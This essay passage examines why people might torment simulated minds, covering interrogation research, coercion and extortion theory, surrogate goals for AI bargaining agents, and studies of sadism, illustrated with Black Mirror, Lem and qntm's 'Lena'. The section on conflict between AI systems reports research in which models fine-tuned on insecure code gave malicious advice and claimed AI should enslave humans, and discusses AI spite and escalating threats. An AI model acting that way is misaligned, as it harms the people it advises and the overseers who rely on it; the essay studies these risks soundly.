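In December 2014 the US Senate's intelligence committee published a summary of its investigation into the CIA's secret prisons. The CIA had used what it called enhanced interrogation techniques, such as waterboarding, on at least 39 of its 119 known prisoners. The committee concluded that these techniques were not effective for getting intelligence or cooperation. Seven of the 39 produced no intelligence. The committee examined the twenty claims of success that the CIA had cited most often and found each of them wrong in some basic respect. In the hunt for Osama bin Laden, the prisoner who gave the most accurate information about bin Laden's courier did so before the CIA used the techniques on him.

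Some prisoners invented information. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, whom the CIA waterboarded at least 183 times, told his interrogators about a plan to recruit Black American Muslims in Montana. He later said he had made it up because he thought it was what they wanted to hear.

The CIA rejected the main conclusion. It said that prisoners subjected to the techniques had provided useful intelligence, and that nobody could know whether gentler questioning would have produced the same information. The committee's Republican members also objected that its staff had not interviewed the officers involved. The CIA's point about gentler questioning is fair, since nobody can question the same prisoner twice from the same starting point, but it also means the agency couldn't show that the torture had been necessary.

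The neuroscientist Shane O'Mara argues in *Why Torture Doesn't Work* (2015) that extreme stress damages the abilities an interrogator relies on, because it disrupts the parts of the brain that retrieve memories. The Center for Victims of Torture's *Expert Voices* describes a volunteer, waterboarded for a BBC programme, who confessed to "being born a bunny rabbit" and afterwards had no memory of saying it. O'Mara points out that torture is not necessarily faster than ordinary questioning.

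Laboratory studies use much milder stress, but their results point the same way. Charles Morgan and colleagues tested more than 500 American military personnel who had gone through mock interrogations during survival training. A day later, 30 percent of those who had faced a highly stressful interrogator could pick him out of a live line-up, compared with 62 percent of those whose interrogator had been calmer. Those memories were formed under stress, whereas a torturer usually wants older ones. In 2000, Dominique de Quervain and colleagues tested older memories by giving volunteers a stress hormone before asking them to recall words learned the previous day. The hormone reduced the number of words they remembered.

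Tiredness makes false confessions more likely too. In 2016 Steven Frenda and colleagues falsely accused volunteers of pressing a forbidden key on a computer. Half of those who had stayed awake all night signed a confession when first asked, compared with 18 percent of those who had slept.

Research on friendlier methods is more encouraging for interrogators. Laurence Alison and colleagues studied recordings of British police interviewing terrorism suspects and reported in 2013 that respectful, flexible interviewers got more useful information, while even a little hostility reduced it. Talkative suspects may have made their interviewers friendlier, so this doesn't prove that friendliness caused the difference. Training studies partly address this problem. Laure Brimbal and colleagues taught 67 American investigators to build rapport and reported in 2021 that they used it more afterwards, and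 that interviewees who felt more rapport cooperated and disclosed more.

Matt's method in the outpost resembles one that psychologists have tested. Hanns Scharff, a German interrogator in the Second World War, chatted with captured pilots, seldom asked direct questions and acted as if he already knew nearly everything. In experiments by Pär Anders Granhag and colleagues, volunteers playing informants generally revealed more new information to an interviewer who used Scharff's technique than to one who asked direct questions, and tended to underestimate how much they had revealed.

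### What resets and copies would fix

Torture sometimes fails because it wears the prisoner out. Resetting the copy would undo exhaustion and injury, so the interrogator could begin every session with a subject who was rested and not yet hostile. But a reset wouldn't help the subject remember anything while in pain.

Copies also seem to offer a way to catch lies. Suppose an interrogator tortures two copies of a man separately and asks each for a four-digit code that the man doesn't know. If each copy made up a number at random, the chance of a match would be one in 10,000, so the interrogator might take matching answers as proof.

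But copies of one man don't make things up independently. If he falls back on his mother's year of birth 40 percent of the time, the chance that two copies both give that year is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent. Among ten copies, about four would give it, and the interrogator might think he had found the code. If the interrogator restarted the copies from exactly the same state and treated them identically, all ten might give the same answer, and he would learn nothing new from the last nine.

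He would learn more by treating the copies differently. He could hint to five copies that an accomplice lives in Leeds and to the other five that she lives in Cardiff. If the answers followed the hints, he would know that his own questions were producing them. No real interrogator can run this test on a single prisoner. The test might have exposed the Montana story quickly.

Even so, copying a man who doesn't have the information won't produce it. Ten copies of Kovacs would all deny being Ryker, and captors convinced that he was Ryker could take this as a sign of excellent training. Copies would also repeat a sincere mistake, since each would remember the same wrong street or face with the same confidence. The surest check is to test the answer outside the simulation. Catherine can try Brandon's code on the lock, but there is no similarly direct way to test a confession to an old murder.

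Fast simulation ought to weaken the usual excuse for torture, which is that there is no time for anything gentler. At the speed of Joe's cookie, a month of patient conversation would take just over a minute. But Matt has an ordinary brain and can't talk that fast, so he can't have kept Joe company for five years in 70 minutes. Most of those years must have been either lonely or imaginary. Solitude and automated pain need no supervision and work at any speed, but a friend has to live through the same months as the prisoner. A government that wanted quick results from kindness would have to copy its best interrogator as well, and then decide what to do with the copy.

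## Coercion: torment used to force obedience or concessions

Some captors torment simulated minds to turn them into servants. They need continued obedience, whereas an interrogator is finished once the prisoner gives up the information. Others hurt the minds inside a simulation to force a concession from someone outside it.

A coercive threat is a promise to cause harm unless someone obeys or gives something up. The simulated mind may be the one who has to obey, or a hostage whose suffering puts pressure on someone else. Either way, the coercer makes a demand of a particular target, whereas a government that relies on deterrence announces a standing rule to a whole public and hopes that nobody will break it. However, the American strategist Daniel Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, counts both blackmail and deterrence as coercion because both use threats to influence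 another person's choice.

### How Matt breaks Greta's copy

In "White Christmas", Greta's copy refuses to run the house, so Matt leaves her alone in the white room, first for three weeks of her time and then for six months. According to Reactor, she comes out desperate for anything to do and is soon looking after the temperature of Greta's floor and the colour of her toast. The reviewer finds this ending in some ways worse than the deaths in the episode's other stories, because the chores never end and the real Greta doesn't give her copy a second thought.

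Most threats are hard or expensive to carry out, which gives the victim a reason to doubt them. Matt can carry this one out in a few seconds. At £60 an hour, five seconds of his time would cost his company about 8p. He could repeat it all afternoon, and after the first three weeks the copy has no reason to think he is bluffing.

The empty room also changes what she wants. A blackmailer who threatens to publish a letter makes refusal worse, but he does not make paying him any more pleasant. Six months without any stimulation makes refusal terrible and also makes housework attractive. By the end Matt hardly has to threaten her, because he can offer her the console as a kindness.

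Once at work, Greta's copy controls the heating and could make the real Greta uncomfortable. Her owner therefore needs her to remember the white room and stay afraid. An interrogator can reset a copy after every failed attempt, but if Matt reset Greta's copy to her first morning, she would have no memory of being punished and would refuse him again.

### Managed cooperation in "Lena"

The short story "Lena" (2021), by qntm (the British writer Sam Hughes), imagines owners who do reset their workers. It is written as a future encyclopedia article about a computer file containing a brain scan of Miguel Acevedo, a young neurology researcher who agreed to the scan in 2031. The file has become a standard upload that people all over the world copy and put to work. The title alludes to a photograph of the model Lena Forsén that engineers used for decades as a standard test image.

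Most uploads in the story wake up disoriented and then panic. Before they will work, their owners put them through procedures with names like "red-washing", which qntm doesn't explain. Acevedo wakes up calm and keen because he had looked forward to being an upload. Operators keep him that way by lying to him. He works best if they tell him it is the second quarter of 2033, when the research would still have been new and exciting. If the job requires him to know the real date, they tell him that the original Acevedo is enjoying his retirement, because he becomes withdrawn and uncooperative when he learns that the man is dead.

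His goodwill runs out on menial jobs. The quality of his work starts to fall after 200 to 300 subjective hours, and he revolts about 100 hours later. According to the article, he responds to "red motivation", which presumably means pain, but poorly.

An owner who has a willing worker on file has little need for coercion. When a copy rebels, the owner can delete it and start another from the original file, as eager as the first one was. Matt can't do this with Greta's copy because she is unwilling from the start. The demand for coercion in such a world would come mostly from people who needed one particular mind to cooperate, or who had nobody willing to copy. Using resets instead of fear doesn't make Acevedo's copies happy. The original Acevedo eventually calls the scan the greatest mistake of his life and wants all of them deleted.

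### When a threat works

*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on a website about s-risks, begins with a simple case in which Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice can press a button that would destroy all of Bob's money but cost her $500, and she threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000.

Bob should give in when

p × H > C

Here p is Bob's estimate of the probability that Alice will press the button if he refuses, H is the harm to him if she does, and C is the cost of conceding. The condition has the same form as the one for deterrence. With H at $10,000 and C at $1,000, Bob should pay if he thinks p is above 10 percent.

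But once Bob has refused, pressing the button would cost Alice $500 and gain her nothing. If he thinks she is sensible, he will expect her to give up. Ellsberg lists four ways to make a costly threat believable, all of which Alice could try:

- She could bind herself irrevocably, perhaps by wiring the button to a timer that only Bob's payment can stop.
- She could put up a forfeit. If she gives a friend $600 to keep in case she backs down, pressing the button becomes the cheaper choice.
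- She could leave Bob unsure what it would be rational for her to do.
- She could appear to be irrational. Ellsberg adds that Hitler managed this by actually being irrational.

Bob also has to consider whether paying Alice would encourage others to threaten him. If it would attract five more people with buttons and the same demand, conceding would cost him $6,000 in total, and he should pay only if he thinks the probability is above 60 percent. The essay suggests that this is why many people feel strongly that people should never give in, and why the United States has a public policy of refusing ransom demands from terrorists.

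Alice also has to convince Bob that she won't press the button after he pays. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's remark that coercion requires the other side to be better off obeying as well as worse off disobeying. Suppose Bob thinks there is an even chance that Alice will press the button if he refuses. Refusing then costs him $5,000 on average. If he thinks she is just as likely to press it after taking his $1,000, paying costs him $1,000 plus half of the remaining $9,000, or $5,500 on average. So he should keep his money, even though he takes her threat seriously.

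Real victims also refuse to comply when they doubt that it will help them. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of a book on international coercion, describes the WannaCry attack of May 2017, in which hackers locked the files on 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 for each. The hackers gave victims no good reason to believe that paying would unlock anything, and after a week only about 300 had paid.

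Someone who holds simulated hostages would find it even harder than a kidnapper does to reassure his target. A kidnapper can hand over the person he took, but someone who promises to delete a tormented copy can always keep another, and nobody can prove that he has no backups.

### Hostages in the Hyperion novels

In Dan Simmons's *Hyperion* (1989) and *The Fall of Hyperion* (1990), a bladed creature called the Shrike impales people on an enormous tree of steel thorns, where they stay alive in agony. Their bodies actually lie in rows in a building, wired to a simulation of the tree.

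The machines behind the Shrike want to catch part of a god, and they hope that enough pain will draw it out of hiding. In the far future, a god that machines built is at war with one that arose from humanity, and a part of the human god called Empathy has fled back in time to escape the fighting. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes the victims' anguish as bait for a merciful God.

The machines hurt people as bait and wait for Empathy to appear. This isn't quite a threat, because they make no demand and don't promise to free anybody if Empathy comes. But like a hostage-taker's plan, theirs relies on the target caring about the victims. A vengeful god would ignore the tree, so it would be useless to the machines.

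For a hostage-taker, H depends on how many hostages he has and how much the target minds their suffering. Suppose he threatens to torment copies for a year unless the target pays him $1 million, and she thinks there is an even chance that he will do it. If she would pay $1,000 to spare one copy that year, the threat works once there are more than 2,000 copies. If she would pay $10,000, it works with more than 200, and if she doesn't care about the copies at all, it won't work with any number.

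Compassion makes a person easier to threaten and harder to protect. To threaten a selfish man, a coercer has to reach his body or his bank account, which he probably guards. A coercer can also threaten a compassionate person by hurting anyone she cares about, and she can't guard them all. A coercer who can copy minds doesn't even need to kidnap anyone, because he can torment the copies instead.

Compassionate people shouldn't necessarily give in more often, because someone who cares about today's hostages presumably cares about tomorrow's too, and giving in encourages people to take more hostages. Empathy would also have to consider how its capture might affect everyone who isn't on the tree.

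*Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that threats against something many agents value give all of them a reason to retaliate, so a target whose values are widely shared may have powerful allies. Suppose Bob also has a button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and he is certain to use it if she uses hers. Carrying out her threat would now cost Alice $2,500 instead of $500, and it would do 4.4 times as much harm to Bob as to her, down from 20 times. Hostages in a simulation can't retaliate, so somebody outside would have to do it for them.

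### Threats that fail

If Bob pays and Alice keeps her word, nobody presses the button. The destruction happens when threats fail, and a coercer may be willing to let many of them fail.

Suppose Alice has bound herself to press the button whenever someone refuses to pay, and she threatens 100 people who each have $10,000. Ninety of them think there is more than a 10 percent chance that she is telling the truth, which makes $1,000 worth paying. Fifty of those people think the chance is above 30 percent, which makes $3,000 worth paying.

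| Alice's demand | People who pay | Alice's profit | Other people's money destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 90 | $85,000 | $100,000 |
| $3,000 | 50 | $125,000 | $500,000 |

The larger demand earns Alice an extra $40,000 by destroying an extra $400,000 that belonged to other people. She doesn't want to ruin anyone, but each person she ruins costs her only $500.

Sechser argues that states face the same choice. Larger demands bring more if they succeed but are more likely to lead to war, and militarily powerful states are tempted to take the risk. In 1939 Stalin demanded territory and bases from Finland, believing that the Finns would not dare to resist. The Finns fought, and perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers died in a war that Stalin had wanted to avoid. Finland eventually lost more territory than he had first demanded. Sechser also concludes that coercion is more likely to succeed against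 a target with a reputation for stubbornness, because the coercer will ask for less.

A virtual hell would give its owner great power to hurt while using few resources. If Sechser is right about power, the owner would make bold demands, meet many refusals, and then have to run the hell or lose his credibility. Alice's button can ruin Bob only once, but an owner who threatens to torment hostages until the target gives in could have to continue indefinitely. If the target dies without giving in, an automatic system could keep tormenting the hostages because nobody would be left to meet the demand.

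### Conflict between AI systems

The Center on Long-Term Risk takes threats of this kind more seriously than most research groups. According to Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda*, the center's main concern is suffering that advanced AI systems deliberately cause during conflicts with one another.

AI systems might be much better than people at Ellsberg's first technique, binding themselves irrevocably. DiGiovanni gives an example in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published by the Center in April 2026. Two AIs are negotiating over a resource, and each can lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of it. If neither can immediately see what the other has done, both may lock in the demand and find out too late that together they have asked for 120 percent. Each could promise to back down if the demands clash, but doing so would invite the other to demand more, so both may prefer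 not to promise.

Taylor wants researchers to measure traits that would make an AI more likely to start such conflicts or make them worse:

- Spite is a preference for frustrating what others want.
- Vengefulness is spite toward those who the system believes have wronged it.
- Punitiveness is a tendency to inflict or recommend large punishments on wrongdoers.
- Some systems may tend to make large threats or to escalate conflicts.
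- Others may be indifferent to risk or even attracted to it, and so more willing to gamble on a fight.

These traits are hard to test for. Punitiveness can look like fair enforcement of a reasonable rule, and nobody can stage a realistic war between powerful AIs to check whether the tests predict what would happen in one. Researchers who train a model to resist exploitation might also accidentally make it more punitive.

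The Center on Long-Term Risk now studies how such traits arise, treating spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness as parts of "personas", or sets of traits that tend to appear together. This approach owes much to a surprising result summarised in *Research*, the group's catalogue of its publications. Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code without telling the user. Some of the models then gave malicious advice about unrelated subjects and claimed that AI should enslave humans. In some cases as many as half of their answers were misaligned. In its review of 2025, the group also mentions unpublished experiments on whether training models on zero-sum games makes them spiteful in general.

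One remedy is "inoculation prompting", which Daniel Tan and colleagues described in 2025. Trainers explicitly ask a model for the unwanted trait while training it on data that contains the trait, and then stop asking. The trained model shows the trait much less than it otherwise would, apparently because it didn't need to change its general character to produce what the trainers had asked for. But Kajetan Dymkiewicz and colleagues reported in 2026 that prompts resembling the original request can still bring the trait out.

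### Surrogate goals

The Center's other approach accepts that some threats will fail and tries to make those failures harmless. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld came up with the idea in unpublished work in 2016.

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that someone adopts, or gives to an AI agent, so that threats will target it instead of anything that matters. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017), the first published account, gives the example of a woman who fears death threats and changes her values so that she also cares intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. A blackmailer can now threaten to make the sphere rather than to kill her. She may still pay him, but if she refuses and he carries out his threat, he makes the sphere and she is unharmed. Baumann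 suggests that people who react strongly when someone burns a flag may already have something like a surrogate goal, though he admits this is debatable.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives a business example. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob tells the AI agent that handles such matters for him to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending $100 on the advertisements.

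Suppose the advertisements would cost Bob $1,000 in lost business, and his agent gives in to 40 percent of threats. If Alice makes 100 threats against his business, she carries out 60 of them, which costs her $6,000 and Bob $60,000. If she threatens to burn money instead, the agent still gives in 40 times and she still loses $6,000 on the other 60, but Bob loses nothing. Alice is just as likely to get what she wants, so she has no reason to object. If the agent gave in slightly more often to threats of burning money, she would have a reason to prefer them.

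This works only if Alice believes that the agent really cares about the burning. The agent must also care the right amount. If it cared less about burning money than about advertisements, Alice would go back to advertisements, and if it cared more, Bob would have made himself easier to extort.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could adopt this surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money, and checked whether a model gave in to both equally often. The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were long out of date by the time the paper appeared. Explaining the goal in a prompt worked poorly, but a method with three separate prompts worked much better. The first prompt asks the model whether someone is threatening to burn money, and the second asks it to rewrite that threat as an ordinary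 one. The third shows the model only the rewritten threat and asks for a decision, so the model can't be influenced by knowing that the original threat was harmless. Additional training on examples worked about as well as the three prompts but had more side effects, such as making the model try to stop people from burning money when nobody was threatening anyone.

The researchers also had to tell the models to ignore pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. In early tests, even strong models often gave in to these as readily as to real threats.

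A surrogate goal gives a threatener something painless to threaten instead of the harm he had planned. Someone like Alice, who only wants a concession, can accept this substitute, but a sadist or an avenger would refuse it because burning money would not cause the suffering he wants. This is one reason to check AI systems for spite and sadism as well as teach them to bargain.

The substitute might also be painful for some minds. Bob's software presumably doesn't suffer when banknotes are burnt, but an upload who had come to dread platinum spheres as much as death might suffer terribly when somebody made one. To protect a mind that can suffer, the surrogate goal would have to influence the mind's choices without affecting its feelings.

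### Whether the parties would agree

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. DiGiovanni calls a change in how agents bargain *safe* if it leaves all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. The agents therefore don't have to agree on what a fair deal is, which is often what they are fighting about.

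*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) gives an example in which two sides in a dispute agree to play a "token" version of their game. An outcome worth *v* to a player in the original game is worth 0.6*v* + 2 in the token game, so 0 becomes 2 and 4 becomes 4.4. Every outcome in the dispute improves, but the outcomes keep the same order, so the players have no reason to change how they play.

Another method, used in *Surface Detail*, is to fight a simulated war instead of a real one when negotiations fail. An agreement to do this is of little use unless the loser keeps to it, and in the novel the loser doesn't. A simulated war also may not prevent much suffering if the simulated soldiers can feel pain.

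The main objection is that making conflict less harmful gives everyone a reason to bargain harder. Once burning money can't hurt Bob, he would want his agent to refuse every time. Alice would notice and return to advertisements. Likewise, an AI that would have asked for 50 percent of a resource might ask for 60 percent if it expected a failed negotiation to end in a harmless simulation. The other side would be foolish to join a scheme that encouraged this.

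DiGiovanni discusses two conditions that might reassure the other side. The first is that the AI makes the same demand whether or not the other side joins the scheme. The second is that it makes the demand it would have made if it had known in advance that the other side wouldn't join. An AI that asks everybody for 60 percent, but would have asked for 50 if it had not been counting on the scheme, meets the first condition and fails the second. Researchers haven't settled whether the second is necessary. If it is, an AI may need to adopt its surrogate goal before it decides what to demand, while it still has something to lose from a threat.

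The best reply to the objection comes from a 2024 paper by DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé. The paper's summary, *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, says that agents who are transparent enough to one another have selfish reasons to avoid catastrophic failures. The paper constructs strategies that, if everyone adopts them, guarantee each agent at least as much as it would get from the peaceful deal it likes least.

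But the result assumes that the agents commit independently, that each can verify how the other would have responded to different commitments, and that neither expects the other to bargain harder after refusing to take part. DiGiovanni hopes to relax these assumptions. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* raises the more ordinary difficulty that people often don't fully know how attractive different threats are. Bob may not know whether Alice would find it easier to burn $100 or to spend it on advertisements, and she has little reason to tell him.

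## Entertainment and profit: torment for an audience or an owner

When torment is entertainment rather than blackmail, someone usually wants the torment itself, but not everyone involved has to. One person may enjoy the victim's pain, another may pay to watch it without believing it is real, and the machine's owner may care only about the money.

The sadist, the spectator and the owner would stop for different reasons. The sadist would no longer enjoy the torment if it were proved that the victims feel nothing, while proof that they do feel pain might drive the spectator away. The owner would care about either proof only if it affected ticket sales.

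### Sadism and spite

Psychologists usually define sadism by pleasure. *What is malevolence?*, an essay on dangerous personality traits, quotes one such definition: "the tendency to enjoy causing, or simply observing, others' suffering". Jim Buhler, who writes about s-risks, instead defines a sadist as someone who wants more suffering for its own sake, at least in some circumstances, whether or not they enjoy it.

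Buhler therefore counts the wish that the deserving suffer as sadism, which makes most retributivists sadists of a kind. They would probably object, and the word does hide a difference, since a judge who thinks a thief deserves two years in prison wants him released after that. But Buhler is concerned with what people might do with great power, and a prisoner is little better off if his tormentor doesn't enjoy tormenting him.

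*What is malevolence?* reports that over 16 percent of more than 37,000 survey respondents agreed that they "would like to make some people suffer", even if they had to suffer too. Those who agreed may have been thinking of someone like an abusive stepfather or a war criminal, so many of them may be sadists only in Buhler's sense.

His definition also excludes some people who look sadistic. A crowd at a bullfight may enjoy the danger and the matador's skill and not care about the bull. Such a crowd would be just as happy with a bull that felt nothing, as long as it charged equally well. Baumann classes suffering caused by entertainment as incidental for much the same reason.

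Spite is the wish to frustrate what others want, and it doesn't require causing them pain. A spiteful rival might want a painter's canvases burned even if the painter died believing they hung in a museum. A sadist would rather tell her they had burned, even if they hadn't. If an upload wanted above all to stay alive, a purely spiteful enemy could delete her painlessly, while a sadist would keep her running to make her suffer.

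The two motives often go together, as when someone eats meat in front of a vegetarian to enjoy upsetting her. Buhler still wants to separate them, because a little spite can be useful. Bullies tend to avoid people who will retaliate even when doing so hurts them too.

### A kingdom in a box

In Stanisław Lem's *The Seventh Sally or How Trurl's Own Perfection Led to No Good* (1965), a tormentor receives his victims as a gift. The inventor Trurl finds a deposed tyrant, Excelsius, alone on the asteroid where his subjects exiled him. Excelsius demands his throne back, but Trurl won't endanger the real subjects, so he builds the king a miniature kingdom in a glass-topped box three feet long, with knobs for starting wars and collecting taxes. A year inside takes hardly a minute outside, which is at least half a million times normal speed.

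Trurl goes home proud of having pleased the tyrant without hurting anybody. His friend Klapaucius is horrified and objects that the people in the box work, suffer and die. Trurl answers that they are only a model, and that their births and loves are electrons moving as he arranged. Klapaucius replies that anyone who looked inside Trurl's head would also see only electrons. "A sufferer is one who behaves like a sufferer," he says, and he challenges Trurl to prove that the subjects feel nothing.

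Trurl can't prove that the subjects he built for Excelsius only imitate suffering, because he designed them to make such a proof impossible. Otherwise Excelsius would sooner or later have realised that he was ruling puppets, and ruling would have lost its dignity. Anyone who builds a hell for a private customer who needs real victims has the same problem, because the customer will test them and fake victims would have to pass every test. Klapaucius thinks that victims who could do that would really be suffering.

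Klapaucius's rule that whoever behaves like a sufferer is one is too simple, because an actor playing a dying king behaves like a sufferer without suffering. But Trurl's subjects have no life offstage in which they could stop acting. Trurl also admits that the processes in the box organise themselves, so nobody is directing the subjects' behaviour. When the two inventors fly back to rescue the subjects, they find that the subjects have broken out of the box, covered the asteroid with cities, discovered atomic energy and put Excelsius into orbit as a moon, none of which Trurl had planned. The subjects could evidently think, although a stubborn sceptic might still deny that they felt anything.

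Klapaucius calls Excelsius a sadist, which is only partly fair, because the king uses much of the suffering to make his subjects worship him. He beheads some and rewards others, and they cheer when he cancels one death penalty and lightens a tax. He might have been content with subjects who adored him from the start, but Trurl didn't offer him any.

On the way to the asteroid, Trurl also discovers how hard it is to close a hell. He starts to say that he will destroy the kingdom, but stops when he realises what that would mean. He suggests an election, but Klapaucius points out that Trurl made everyone either a feudal lord or a shiftless vassal, and would have to alter their minds to change that.

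### Robert Daly's crew

In the *Black Mirror* episode "USS Callister" (2017), the tormentor builds the simulation himself. Robert Daly is the chief technical officer of a company that makes an online game, and his colleagues treat him poorly. At home he plays a private version of the game, modelled on his favourite old space series, with copies of those colleagues as his crew. He makes the copies from traces of their DNA. (DNA doesn't contain memories, and an early draft of the script gave everybody a recording implant to explain how the copies had them.)

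Daly expects his crew to adore him. When the copy of a new programmer, Nanette Cole, refuses his orders, he removes her face so that she can't breathe until she gives in. He turns another woman into a monster. He also copies the young son of his business partner, James Walton, and kills the boy's copy in front of Walton's copy.

Much of this is coercion, since Nanette gets her face back when she obeys. But if Daly had wanted only obedience, he could have used his skills as a game programmer to write characters who admired him and felt nothing. Instead, he copied people who had slighted him, and he wanted them to know who was in charge. When the copy who has to play the villain begs for death, Daly mockingly refuses, saying that killing is against the fleet's code. He gains no obedience by refusing, so this looks like sadism.

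The crew eventually escape into the public game, and Daly dies after becoming trapped in his private one. Reactor notes that some of the copies have by then spent years in his hell and have changed so much that it is doubtful they still count as copies.

In the 2025 sequel, "USS Callister: Into Infinity", people other than Daly harm the copies, for different reasons. The crew survive by robbing players of the public game, who take them for cheats or glitches and shoot at them without knowing that the crew can really die. The real Walton has secretly put a copy of Daly at the centre of the game and forced him to design new planets there, alone and indefinitely. Walton wants the planets, and the copy's loneliness is a side effect, like the night watchman's in his simulated cellar. That loneliness makes the copy dangerous. He offers to help Nanette's copy, but then tries to keep a duplicate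 of her for company and attacks her when she objects.

### Experiments on everyday sadism

Few people are like Daly, but psychologists have looked for milder forms of his pleasure in ordinary students. Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013), in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, offered 71 psychology students a choice of four unpleasant jobs: killing bugs, helping the experimenter kill bugs, cleaning dirty toilets or putting up with painfully cold water. Students who chose to kill bugs had to drop live pill bugs named Muffin, Ike and Tootsie into a modified coffee grinder and force down the lid. The machine made a crunching sound, but a barrier kept the bugs away from the blades.

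Nineteen students chose to kill, nineteen to help, twenty-four to clean and nine to endure the cold. The students had also rated statements such as "Hurting people is exciting". Each increase of one standard deviation in sadism score roughly doubled the odds of a crueller choice, after controlling for sex, fear of bugs and unpleasant traits other than sadism. The result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out sex and fear of bugs, so it isn't very robust.

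In a second experiment, another 71 students played a game in which they could blast noise at an opponent who never retaliated. Some could do so immediately, and those with high scores for sadism or psychopathy gave stronger blasts. Others first had to count letters in paragraphs of nonsense text, and only sadism predicted which of them would do this work. A person who works for the chance to hurt a harmless stranger resembles the warehouse owner who keeps paying to run the cellar. But once the researchers allowed for other traits, the link between sadism and willingness to work also fell short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.08).

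Chester, DeWall and Enjaian (2019), in *Sadism and Aggressive Behavior*, reported eight larger studies with a total of 2,255 participants. David Chester describes them in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. In several, participants chose how loud a noise to play into someone's headphones, and in another they chose how much hot sauce a person who hated spicy food would have to eat. More sadistic participants were more aggressive and enjoyed the aggression more, and they were often as hard on innocent people as on people who had insulted them.

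In one study, researchers told half of the participants that the noise had given the victim a painful migraine, and the other half that it had been only a little annoying. Sadists enjoyed the aggression more than others did if they thought the victim had suffered, but less if they thought the noise had done no harm.

This supports Trurl's guess about his customer. A fake hell could satisfy a sadist too, but it would be harder to keep up than a fake hell meant to deter, because someone who has paid for real suffering has good reason to check that it is real.

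The sadists' pleasure didn't last, and they soon reported more sadness and anger than other participants. Chester suggests that they might then look for another victim, as a drinker might treat a hangover with more drink. Practice may also make cruelty more pleasant. *Sadism and Personality Disorders*, a 2023 review, cites a bug-grinding study in which participants first had to grind either one bug or five. Those who started with five had a more favourable change in mood.

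Both findings cast doubt on the hope that harmless simulated victims would satisfy sadists and so protect real people. Simulated victims do have some appeal. Among 216 people in *Are everyday sadists specifically attracted to violent video games*, those with higher sadism scores tended to play violent games more (a correlation of 0.33). But some players, known as griefers, go online to ruin the game for other people, and a computer-controlled character can't give them the same satisfaction.

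People also abuse existing AI systems and robots, and researchers have only begun to study why. Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues interviewed 23 children who had seriously mistreated a robot in a Japanese shopping centre, some by kicking or punching it. Most were curious about its reactions or enjoyed the abuse, and about half thought the robot could perceive what they were doing. In 2022 the website Futurism reported that some users of Replika, a companion chatbot, insulted and threatened their artificial girlfriends and then posted the conversations online. In August 2025 Anthropic let two of its Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users as a last resort. One of the models had shown what the company called apparent distress in tests. Anthropic said it was highly uncertain whether its models had any moral status, and described the change as a low-cost precaution. The protection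 is limited because the user can start another conversation immediately. That same month, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, argued that there was no evidence that current systems were conscious, and that companies should avoid building systems that seemed conscious.

### The visitors to the Black Museum

In "Black Museum", another *Black Mirror* episode from 2017, customers pay to torture a copy of a man. Rolo Haynes, who used to recruit people to try experimental medical technology, runs a roadside museum of gadgets linked to crimes. Its main exhibit is a copy of Clayton Leigh, whom a court sentenced to death for murder, perhaps wrongly. According to TV Obsessive, Clayton signed over the rights to his copy on the understanding that his family would get the profits, although his wife begged him not to. Visitors pull a lever to electrocute the copy, which appears as a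 hologram. Each visitor then takes home a keyring containing another copy of him that remains in agony for ever.

Some of the first visitors may have thought that a murderer deserved to be shocked, and some may have taken the hologram for a clever special effect. Others presumably came because they knew he could feel the current.

The second group might have been uncomfortable despite their disbelief. In 2006 Mel Slater and colleagues reported an experiment in which 34 people gave electric shocks to a woman they knew was only computer graphics. The eleven who communicated with her by text gave every shock the researchers asked for. The 23 who could see and hear her protest showed signs of stress as a group, as if she were real. Six of them stopped early, and the other seventeen carried on to the end.

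Crowds outside fiction have also enjoyed pain they knew was real. In Waco, Texas, in May 1916, at least 10,000 people watched a mob torture and burn Jesse Washington, a Black teenager whom a jury had just convicted of murder. A local photographer sold pictures of the killing as postcards. The postcards are a close parallel to the keyrings, although only the keyrings make the victim suffer again.

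In the episode, public protests eventually keep most visitors away. Those who still come are sadists and rich white supremacists, and they abuse Clayton's copy until he no longer responds to anything. A partial boycott can easily leave sadists as a larger share of the audience. Suppose a museum has 1,000 visitors a month and 50 of them are sadists. If protests keep away 90 percent of the others and none of the sadists, 95 ordinary visitors remain, and sadists make up about a third of the audience. An owner who has lost most of his income will be tempted to give the sadists what they want.

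The keyrings would soon cause more suffering than the lever. If 100 people a day bought one, there would be 36,500 keyrings after a year, and together they would add a hundred years of agony every day. Few customers can have wanted nearly that much suffering. Many would probably have settled for a recording, which would look the same on a keyring.

Reactor says that Rolo sees the copies as code but enjoys what happens to them. If Chester is right about sadists, Rolo's enjoyment can't be sadistic if he truly believes that the copies feel nothing. He may just love putting on a show. TV Obsessive says that Rolo first wanted celebrities for the exhibit and settled for a convict because the rights were easier to get, which suggests he wanted an attraction more than a victim.

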